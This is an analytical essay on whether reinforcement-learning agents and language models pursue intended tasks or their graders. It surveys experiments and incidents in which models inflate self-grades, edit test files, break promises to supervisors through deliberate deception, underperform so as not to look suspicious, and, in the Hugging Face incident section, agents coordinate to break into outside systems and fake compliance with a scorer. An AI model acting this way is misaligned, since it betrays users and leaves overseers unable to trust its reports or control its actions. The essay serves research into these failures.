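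## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning pursue the task or the grader?

A language model first learns to predict text, including text about software tests, exam marking and reinforcement learning itself. By the time reinforcement learning begins, it can already describe what a reward is and guess what a test will check, which the CoinRun network could not do. A language model might therefore work out what earns reward in an unfamiliar task and aim for it from the start.

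The reward usually comes from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's output, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote. A model that does what the user wants and a model that does what the grader rewards get the same scores whenever the grader is right. The problem resembles the magic box and the camera more than the coin and the wall, because the grader's score produces the reward.

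A model that satisfies the grader but not the user may value the score. It may instead have a habit, reinforced by training, of satisfying checks without considering the score. Or it may believe that passing the check is the task. These explanations predict different behaviour when someone changes what the model knows.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model values the score | It abandons the check when it learns that something else determines the score, and pursues that instead, even against the user's stated wish |
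| It has a habit of satisfying checks | It keeps satisfying the check after learning that the check no longer affects the score |
| It took passing the check to be the task | It stops when someone states the real task clearly, even if stopping lowers its score |

### When a model's own grade is its reward

The simplest way to let a model raise its score is to have it grade its own work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) did this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. An external measure also scored every answer. For summaries, this was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

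In the control condition, the external score was the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade of its own answer was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

A short proof shows why full marks should win. Suppose one action always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most $r$, which is below 1. An agent that always takes the first action has a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best gets at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

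$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r > 0$$

If honest summaries score 0.2, an agent gains 0.8 by awarding itself full marks. If honest arithmetic scores 0.95, it gains only 0.05.

When Llama's own grades were its reward, it soon gave its summaries about 0.95, but their external score was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grades exceeded external scores by about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews. Models whose grades didn't affect their reward also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, but not their answers in the other tasks. Much of the inflation in summaries was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and rewarding models for their own grades widened the gap by about 0.37. Some of that increase may reflect worse summaries rather than higher grades.

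A habit of giving high grades is enough to explain this result. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so the model could not have learned from the prompt that its grade was its reward. Training reinforced high grades only in the selfgrade condition, much as it reinforced moving the blocks in REALab. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as additive sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward by themselves in this condition, so Mistral may only have kept a skill that training never penalised.

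An experimenter could tell the trained model that low grades now earn more reward. A model that valued reward would then give itself low grades, while one that gave itself full marks out of habit would keep doing so. If the model graded itself accurately once it was clearly asked to mark honestly, it had probably misunderstood what the grade was for.

### Safety games in text

Several of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, score an agent twice. The agent receives the observed reward, and the hidden score measures how well it did what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the games into text and had four language models play them without any training on the games. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible actions but did not state a goal.

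In Boat Race, the agent should drive round a circuit, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. In one episode, GPT-5-mini spent the last steps moving on and off a single arrow, even after noting that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's behaviour reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of only 9.43, compared with 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. A model that valued the score and understood the game would have completed laps.

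In another game, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile, but it loses reward for doing so when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, whereas an agent pursuing reward would go around the tile when the supervisor was present. The models more likely took the shortest route to the goal without working out what the supervisor did. The gap between GPT-5-mini's observed reward (28.09) and its hidden score (13.39) therefore probably doesn't show that it exploited the supervisor's absence.

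Since the prompts gave no goal, the models may have misread the task. To test this, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 of the Thinking model, which had no such instruction. They conclude that an unclear prompt is not the main problem. But the 31-point rise is what we would expect if misreading the task mattered a great deal, and a difference in skill could account for the remaining gap between the two models. Before the instruction, the Instruct model's observed reward was −19.94, so it was not exploiting the reward successfully either.

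A good hidden score can be just as misleading. One game tests whether an agent avoids being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, about the maximum, because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the observed reward. Before training, they did very badly on both this reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, the two largest moved back and forth over an arrow in Boat Race, earning an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero.

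The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain why they got stuck. It has no critic. It plays a group of episodes from the same starting point, four in this study, and compares each return $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Suppose the model loops over an arrow in three episodes, for a return of 20 each, and wanders in a fourth, for a return of 4. Looping gets an advantage of about +0.6 and wandering about −1.7. Once the model loops in all four episodes, every return equals the average, so the advantages are zero. Laps would give a higher return, but training can't reinforce them if no episode contains one. In the game with the supervisor, the model learned the same shortcut even when the researchers gave credit for individual steps, showed it more of its past moves or prompted it to explore.

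These results favour habit as the explanation for the looping. To check, an experimenter could tell a trained model that each arrow now gives points only once per lap. A model acting from habit would keep looping, while one that valued the score would move on. If the model began to complete laps only when told that laps were the goal, it had probably misread the task.

In another game, several of the trained models learned to walk into water, which ended the episode and stopped a penalty of 1 per step. The transcripts show that the models mistook the water for the goal, although the behavior looks like the Crafter agent's use of lava. Training reinforced the mistake because ending the episode saved them points.

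### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 choose between a grader's known preference and someone else's. None of the models above had to make that choice. The checkpoints were copies saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

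The obvious way to test whether a model pursues the task or the grader is to put the two in conflict in the prompt. In one test, the user asks for an odd number, but a note in the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones. In an example that the researchers selected, a late checkpoint followed the grader instead of the user. But a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In another selected example, the newer GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

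The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, including style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, about a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, Python's compact syntax for building lists, and users prefer explicit loops. The other version swaps the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version, then gave both copies the same programming tasks without mentioning the conflict in the prompt.

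If $R_1$ is the share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ is the share when the grader prefers loops, the grader's influence is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model favors the grader's preference. The documents need to describe both preferences because, when documents in early trials described only one, models responded as if everyone else shared it.

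Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most tests, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four o3 checkpoints, using 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence over coding style grew during training, whether its preferences conflicted with those of users, those of OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others. Results changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

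Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needs a tool to finish a programming task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version swaps the two goals. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, with $\Delta$ calculated from the percentages.

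| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one selected transcript, the late checkpoint writes that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then adds that the grader's tests will fail unless it finishes the task, calls its plan "explicit deception" and carries it out.

A narrow habit can't easily explain these results. The two copies of the model behaved differently, even though the researchers had invented the grader's preferences and none of the documents showed a model acting on them. The model in the selected transcript also didn't misunderstand the task, since it recalled what leadership wanted.

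A misunderstanding is harder to rule out in the tests of coding style. When the models' written reasoning mentioned a preference from the documents, it was almost always the grader's, so the models may have forgotten what users wanted rather than knowingly defied them. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the increase arose because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or because they reasoned for longer and so remembered the documents more often. They concluded that neither adequately explained it.

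The method also cannot distinguish a model that values the score from one with a broad habit of working out what any grader wants and supplying it, or from one that pleases graders to protect some other goal. All three would respond to the documents in the same way. To separate the first two, the documents could describe a grader that still prefers comprehensions but whose scores are no longer used as reward. A model that valued reward should lose interest in the grader, while one with the broad habit should continue to please it. If a plain statement of what the user wanted made the model follow the user, even when that lowered its reward, the result would favour the explanation that the model had misunderstood what the user wanted.

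Højmark and colleagues also describe evidence from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers but submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Claude Fable 5, editing the activations against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This result does not show that the model values approval, because a model that used its knowledge of the grader only to understand the task could also lose reward after such an edit.

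The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

### How far learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of test may have learned only that trick. Højmark and colleagues examined this with two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with reward for passing tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. The researchers gave these models and the originals the same documents about coding style, which mentioned none of the cheats.

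On short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the original shifted by 2 points and the cheating version by 15. A habit of editing test files would not produce these larger shifts. The models seem to have learned something broader about satisfying graders, though the effect was much weaker in Kimi.

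According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding a model for cheating increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such a model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

In inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model during training to do what would otherwise count as cheating, so the rewarded behaviour is no longer forbidden. This reduces the spread of misalignment but does not always prevent it. Permission to cheat should make little difference to a model that already took passing the tests to be the task, so the effect of permission suggests that models trained without it learned partly from breaking a rule they understood. To test whether a trained model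 cheats from habit or because it values the score, an experimenter could tell it that its usual cheat no longer earns reward. A model acting from habit should keep cheating in the same way, while one that values the score should look for another source of reward.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) had earlier studied whether language models would tamper with the reward process. Højmark and colleagues cite both papers when they warn that a model pursuing a grader's approval may eventually try to take control of that process.

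### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must exploit a particular vulnerability in a program and retrieve a string called a flag. Its developers estimate that the intended vulnerability cannot yield the flag in about 30–40% of the tasks. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

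Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. They hoped that data from other ExploitGym runs would show how to get past this check. OpenAI had not actually included the check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks.

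The judgement is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged. The agents' activity fits the reasons they gave. METR estimates that, for more than a day before the attack, most activity on the message board was about ways to fool or tamper with the evaluation.

The investigators had six days on site, so they relied on AI agents to read most of this material. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. The rest ran on an internal model that the investigators could not question.

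The agents probably did not think that any correct flag would complete the task. Their instructions allowed them to use only the intended vulnerability, and they discussed this rule at length while planning how to fake compliance. A narrow habit also explains their behavior poorly, because they spent days preparing for a check that did not exist. They acted on a belief about the scorer, as the o3 checkpoints did after training on the documents.

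Valuing the score fits better, but some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing to get information for the others. Many had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or expected the scorer to fail them anyway. METR also found that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their peers, and one researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent might have wanted the group to beat the test, whatever happened to its own score.

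The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, so we cannot tell whether training had reinforced similar cheating. OpenAI has reported that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May.

Experimenters could rerun the test in a sealed environment and truthfully tell some agents that the scorer checks only the flag. An agent that valued its score should submit the flag and stop, while one with a habit of investigating scorers might keep investigating. They could tell other agents that their task is impossible and that the user wants them to report this, although the report will score zero. An agent that had thought its task was to pass the check should make the report, while one that valued the score should keep looking for a way to pass.

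## Can these experiments separate valuing a feature from expecting reward there?

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level may value reaching the end, or it may value reward and wrongly expect to find it there. Its behavior would be the same in either case. Experimenters can tell a language model that its grader has changed and see what it does next, but they cannot tell a CoinRun agent that the end of the level no longer brings reward.

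The difference matters once an agent can learn from its experience. An agent that values the wall will keep going there after learning that the wall gives no reward, while one that values reward will look for whatever does provide it, which might be the coin or a way to alter the reward channel.

### Four hypotheses and one run

Bayes' rule shows how much the moved-coin test can reveal. We start with four hypotheses about the agent, each with a probability of 0.25, and choose illustrative values for how likely each kind of agent is to run past a coin in the middle of the level.

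| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of running past the coin | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the coin | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Values the wall | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Values reward and expects it at the wall | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Values reward and knows the coin pays | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Since the priors are equal, each posterior is the hypothesis's likelihood $L_i$ divided by the sum of all four:

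$$P(H_i \mid \text{runs past the coin}) = \frac{L_i}{0.05 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.05} = \frac{L_i}{1.9}$$

The run nearly rules out that the agent values the coin, or that it values reward and knows where it is. The two remaining possibilities are equally likely: the agent values the wall, or it values reward and expects it there. The total probability that the agent values reward was 0.5 before the test (0.25 + 0.25) and is still 0.5 afterwards (0.47 + 0.03), so with these numbers we learn where the agent is heading but not whether it values reward.

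Running more episodes does not help separate the two surviving hypotheses, because every similar run multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. If they start out equally likely, each has a probability of almost exactly 0.5 after ten such runs. Someone who initially thought the reward explanation four times as likely as the wall explanation would still think so.

The agent's behavior in the permeable-wall test also fits both explanations. It ran on through the wall, so it may value moving right, or it may expect reward further to the right. The critic's forecast of reward peaked at the wall, so any expectation of reward beyond it would have to be elsewhere in the network, and nobody has found one there.

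Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Two reward functions can fit everything an agent has done but call for different behaviour in a situation it has not met. An experimenter can tell them apart by creating that situation. Moving the coin distinguishes valuing the coin from valuing the wall, but it does not distinguish valuing the wall from expecting reward there, because the agent's expectation stays the same throughout the test.

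Their formula for inferring an agent's goal from its path cannot separate valuing a feature from expecting reward there either, because it compares reward functions over places in the world and has no term for what the agent believes about reward. If an agent heads for the wall because it mistakenly expects reward there, the formula assigns it the goal of reaching the wall.

### Why the agent cannot find out

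Experiments could distinguish the two explanations if the agent could discover its mistake. Everitt and colleagues describe the information it would need to do this. In their setup, an agent that knows the reward function chooses its action from the current state alone. When the reward function has a hidden parameter, such as which object gives reward, the agent also receives its earlier states, actions and rewards, because these carry information about the parameter.

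Langosco and colleagues' agent has none of this. Its policy is a function $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ of the current image, while an agent that learned from an empty visit to the wall would need something like

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Suppose an agent with this history is 95% sure that the wall pays and gives the coin the other 5%. It also knows that whichever object pays does so on 90% of visits. After one visit to the wall without reward, its confidence in the wall falls to

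$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 1} \approx 0.66$$

After a second empty visit, it falls to about 0.16, so an agent that values reward should try the coin. The CoinRun agent that jumped against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it, could not make this update. Its behaviour fits either a fixed attraction to the wall or an expectation of reward there that nothing could correct.

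Memory alone would not be enough. The DeepMind team's CoinRun agents remembered earlier frames and still ran past the coin. In ordinary CoinRun training, reaching the end of the level brings the reward and ends the episode, so an agent never arrives there without being rewarded and has no chance to learn to look elsewhere.

Resuming training during the test would not separate the explanations either. If PPO continued to update the weights on levels with displaced coins, the agent would probably start going to the coin, but the change in behaviour would look the same whether the updates had removed an attraction to the wall or corrected an expectation about it. The forum post *Two notions of a goal* notes that people learn from feedback while they choose actions, whereas an agent whose training has ended continues to choose actions after deployment but no longer learns from feedback in this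 way. The experiment therefore needs an agent that can learn while its weights, and whatever values they encode, stay fixed.

### A wrong goal or a wrong expectation?

For a network that maps images to key presses, it isn't clear that there is a fact about which explanation is right. If $u(x)$ is how much an agent values a place $x$ for itself, $p(x)$ is the probability it gives to finding reward there, and $u_R$ is how much it values reward, then the pull of the place is

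$$A(x) = u(x) + p(x)\,u_R$$

An agent with $u(\text{wall}) = 1$ and $u_R = 0$ is drawn to the wall with strength 1. So is an agent with $u(\text{wall}) = 0$ and $u_R = 1$ that is certain of reward there, and so is any suitable mixture of the two. Behaviour on a single visit reveals only the total. The network may also compute only the total, without representing the two parts separately. The same problem arises in interpreting the network's internals, as with the reader's objection that the maze network's cheese channel might encode a belief instead of a motivation.

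Some agents do use separate models to predict states and rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one such agent, PlaNet, which plans with learned models. One model estimates the current state from past observations and actions. A transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the state each action will lead to, and a reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts the states and total reward each would produce, and refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals.

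If a planner of this kind ran to the wall because its reward model gave the wall a high score, it would literally be expecting reward there, but Ngo and colleagues would still call this a wrong goal. They define an agent's internally represented goals as the outcomes it favours when it selects behaviour by predicting the results, and they count a reward model as a goal if it has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes. A better transition model could then make the agent's behaviour worse, they note, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong place.

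So the same planner has a wrong goal under their definition and a wrong belief if we go by what its reward model predicts. As long as the reward model is frozen, both descriptions lead us to expect the same behavior. We would expect different behavior if the agent revised its reward model after getting no reward at the wall.

### Turner, Cohen and the case for both kinds of goal

Turner, who also worked on the maze network, argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent's computations without becoming what the agent wants. In his example, a person presses a button to reward an agent for putting trash in a can. Training strengthens the computations that led the agent to do this, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. Later, the agent learns that the button produces reward. Turner asks why it would press the button, since its decisions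 so far have been about trash. Pressing it would also train the agent to care about the button, so less trash would end up in the can.

One objection is that an early agent might think "putting trash away will lead to reward", and that training would strengthen this thought along with its others. Turner replies that an agent in a blue room might equally think that putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, and we see no reason to expect that thought. He argues that an agent will come to value something that coincided with reward in the past before it can come to value reward itself. He would therefore favour the explanation that the CoinRun agent is drawn to the right without any belief about reward.

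Turner also makes an argument about selection. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Training that selects for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. The selection of high-reward agents therefore doesn't show that they must want reward. But by the same reasoning, selection doesn't favour the red object over reward, so Turner's prediction depends on which computations the agent has when reward arrives.

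*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers a different agent, one that learns about its goal from what it observes. If we send it a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied us, and "no observation can refute that", because every possible reward is consistent with it. The sheet of paper in front of the camera can refute only the other hypothesis, that the state of the world satisfied us.

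Cohen applied this to goal misgeneralization in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The host described a game in which the agent must reach a star that is always on the right. Cohen said that when the star moves, the agent should try whichever goal it finds more plausible and immediately update on the result. An agent that is certain of either goal fails to test its hypotheses, and he expects this failure to limit how capable it can become. He added that in some of these experiments the agent probably could not update, because it no longer received the reward. Cohen therefore sees running past the coin as a limitation of the agent, and expects a more advanced one to behave differently.

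Turner could accept much of this and still disagree about the outcome, because an agent may work out where reward comes from without wanting it. He compares training to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly pursue other things. In the interview, Cohen replied that evolution is slow and acts only on real lives, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. He said a training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such a situation in advance and adjust the policy to do well in it.

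This reply works only if the algorithm assigns the right reward in the imagined situation. An algorithm that had seen only ordinary CoinRun levels could imagine one with the coin in the middle, but it would have to guess whether reaching the coin or the wall earns the reward. If its reward model predicted reward at the wall, the imagined practice would strengthen the habit of running past the coin. The algorithm would need real feedback on at least a few such levels to learn which one is rewarded.

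Ngo and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that, other things equal, an agent is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal is correlated with reward. The goal may concern features of the environment, such as acquiring resources, which helps with many tasks. It may also concern the feedback mechanism itself, as in "maximize the numerical reward recorded by the human supervisor". One agent might learn several goals, some of them intended, which would then compete in new situations.

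Their rule suggests that the balance could shift toward the reward number as training becomes more varied. In a single game, the wall correlates with reward as reliably as the number does, but across a thousand different tasks, the number still correlates with reward and no single place or object does. Turner concedes that if an agent has to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task reinforces its own skills only narrowly. He adds that such training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. Doing the task at hand also correlates with reward in every task, provided the reward is always correct.

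The disagreement also depends on the algorithm. Turner's essay covers only PPO and similar methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the same forum, notes that the writer gwern disputes his conclusion for a broad range of other algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms the conclusion holds for. A planner like PlaNet is designed to choose actions for their predicted reward. Turner also wrote that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

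### What small networks can tell us about larger ones

Turner's argument applies to the CoinRun and maze agents, and they behaved as it predicts. But they could hardly have done otherwise, since they never had the chance to choose reward over coins or cheese. Cohen's argument makes no prediction about agents that do not test hypotheses. If an agent is about equally likely to run past the coin under both views, seeing it do so should barely change anyone's confidence in either.

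The experiments do support a weaker claim, relevant to both views, that correct reward during training does not determine which of several goals matching that reward an agent will later act on. This held across many seeds and several games, and the explanation does not depend on the network being small. The experiments do not show how a larger agent would resolve the same ambiguity. One that could notice a missing reward might correct itself within a few attempts, as Cohen expects, or it might keep pursuing the same goal anyway.

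The choice of test environments also favoured external proxies. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not in testing, and they modified games to meet this condition. All their candidate goals were places, directions or objects. They acknowledge that other goals, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall, could explain the same behaviour, but say that showing a plausible proxy exists is enough for their purposes.

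This method is sound for demonstrating goal misgeneralization but poor for estimating how often agents value external features rather than reward. If a test offers only places and objects, even an agent that wants reward must go to one of them, so every such test would seem to show an agent valuing an external feature. REALab had the opposite bias, because its training rewarded agents for tampering. Neither setup gave the agent a fair choice between an object and the reward signal.

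### An experiment that would break the tie

A better test would change what the agent expects without changing its values. By the equation for the pull of a place, if feedback reduces $p(\text{wall})$ to zero, any pull that remains is $u(\text{wall})$, the value of the wall itself.

The agent would need a memory that lasts over a block of about ten short episodes on the same level, as in RL². It would see a coin, an end wall and a counter on the screen, and receive the reward number as a separate input. In most training blocks, the coin would be at the wall, and when the agent touched it, the reward would be 10 and the counter would show 10. Other blocks would have no coin, only coloured fruits, one of which would give reward. The rewarded fruit would change from block to block and sometimes within a block. These blocks would teach the agent to abandon things that stop giving reward, without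 separating the coin, the wall and the counter from one another.

The experimenters would then freeze the weights and check that the agent gives up on unfamiliar fruits when they stop giving reward. If it doesn't, the experimenters could learn nothing about its values from the rest of the test. If it does, they would move the coin away from the wall and end each episode as soon as the agent chose one, so that it could not get both. In a final stage, neither the coin nor the wall would give reward. The agent could instead pull a lever that sets the counter to 10 without giving reward, or press a button that gives a reward of 10 while the counter stays at zero.

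| Hypothesis | Only the coin pays, first episode | Only the coin pays, later episodes | Only the wall pays, later episodes | Only the button pays, later episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the coin | Coin | Coin | Coin | Coin |
| Values the wall | Wall | Wall | Wall | Wall |
| Values reward, expects it at the wall | Wall | Coin | Wall | Button |
| Values reward, knows the coin pays | Coin | Coin | Wall | Button |
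| Values the counter | Coin or wall | Coin | Wall | Lever |

The first episode repeats the CoinRun test, and the later ones show whether the agent then changes its behavior, which that test did not. Suppose the agent runs to the wall at first, which leaves the probabilities of the first four hypotheses at 0.03, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.03, as before. It then switches to the coin. If the probability of this switch is 0.05 for an agent that values the wall and 0.9 for each of the others, the probability that the agent values reward and had expected it at the wall rises to about 0.86, and the other three hypotheses are each at about 0.05.

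An agent may also value several of these things to different degrees, so the experimenters should vary how far it must travel for each option. They could offer a small reward of 2 right beside the agent and place the wall at different distances. Suppose the agent discounts by 0.99 per step and at first prefers the wall up to a distance of 160 steps. The wall's pull is then $2 / 0.99^{160}$, or about 10. After several empty visits, the agent prefers the wall only up to 40 steps, which implies a pull of $2 / 0.99^{40}$, or about 3. About 7 of the original 10 came from expecting reward, and about 3 from valuing the wall. An agent that valued only the wall would ignore the small reward however far away the wall was.

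In a footnote to his essay, Turner proposes a similar choice for people, between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. He takes this as a sign that people are at least weakly motivated by experience, as well as by things in the world.

An agent that keeps going to the wall might still value reward and very strongly expect to find it there. If it starts at odds of a million to one that the wall pays, and each empty visit cuts the odds by a factor of ten, it will take six visits to reach even odds. The experimenters should therefore allow more visits than the fruits required and see whether the preference fades. Pressing the button would also be ambiguous, because the agent might want the number itself or take it as a sign that pressing the button is now the task.

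Among the game-playing agents, the one that followed a misleading partner came closest to this test, because it had memory and could see its penalties. If it had valued reward and followed the partner only because it expected to find reward that way, the penalties should have corrected the expectation, yet it kept following. This suggests that it was attracted to following or did so out of habit. But it had only ever trained with reliable partners, so it may not have been able to revise that expectation, and the experiment had no equivalent of the fruits to check. The experimenters also didn't vary how much reward the agent would lose by leaving, or separate the visible reward from the real one.
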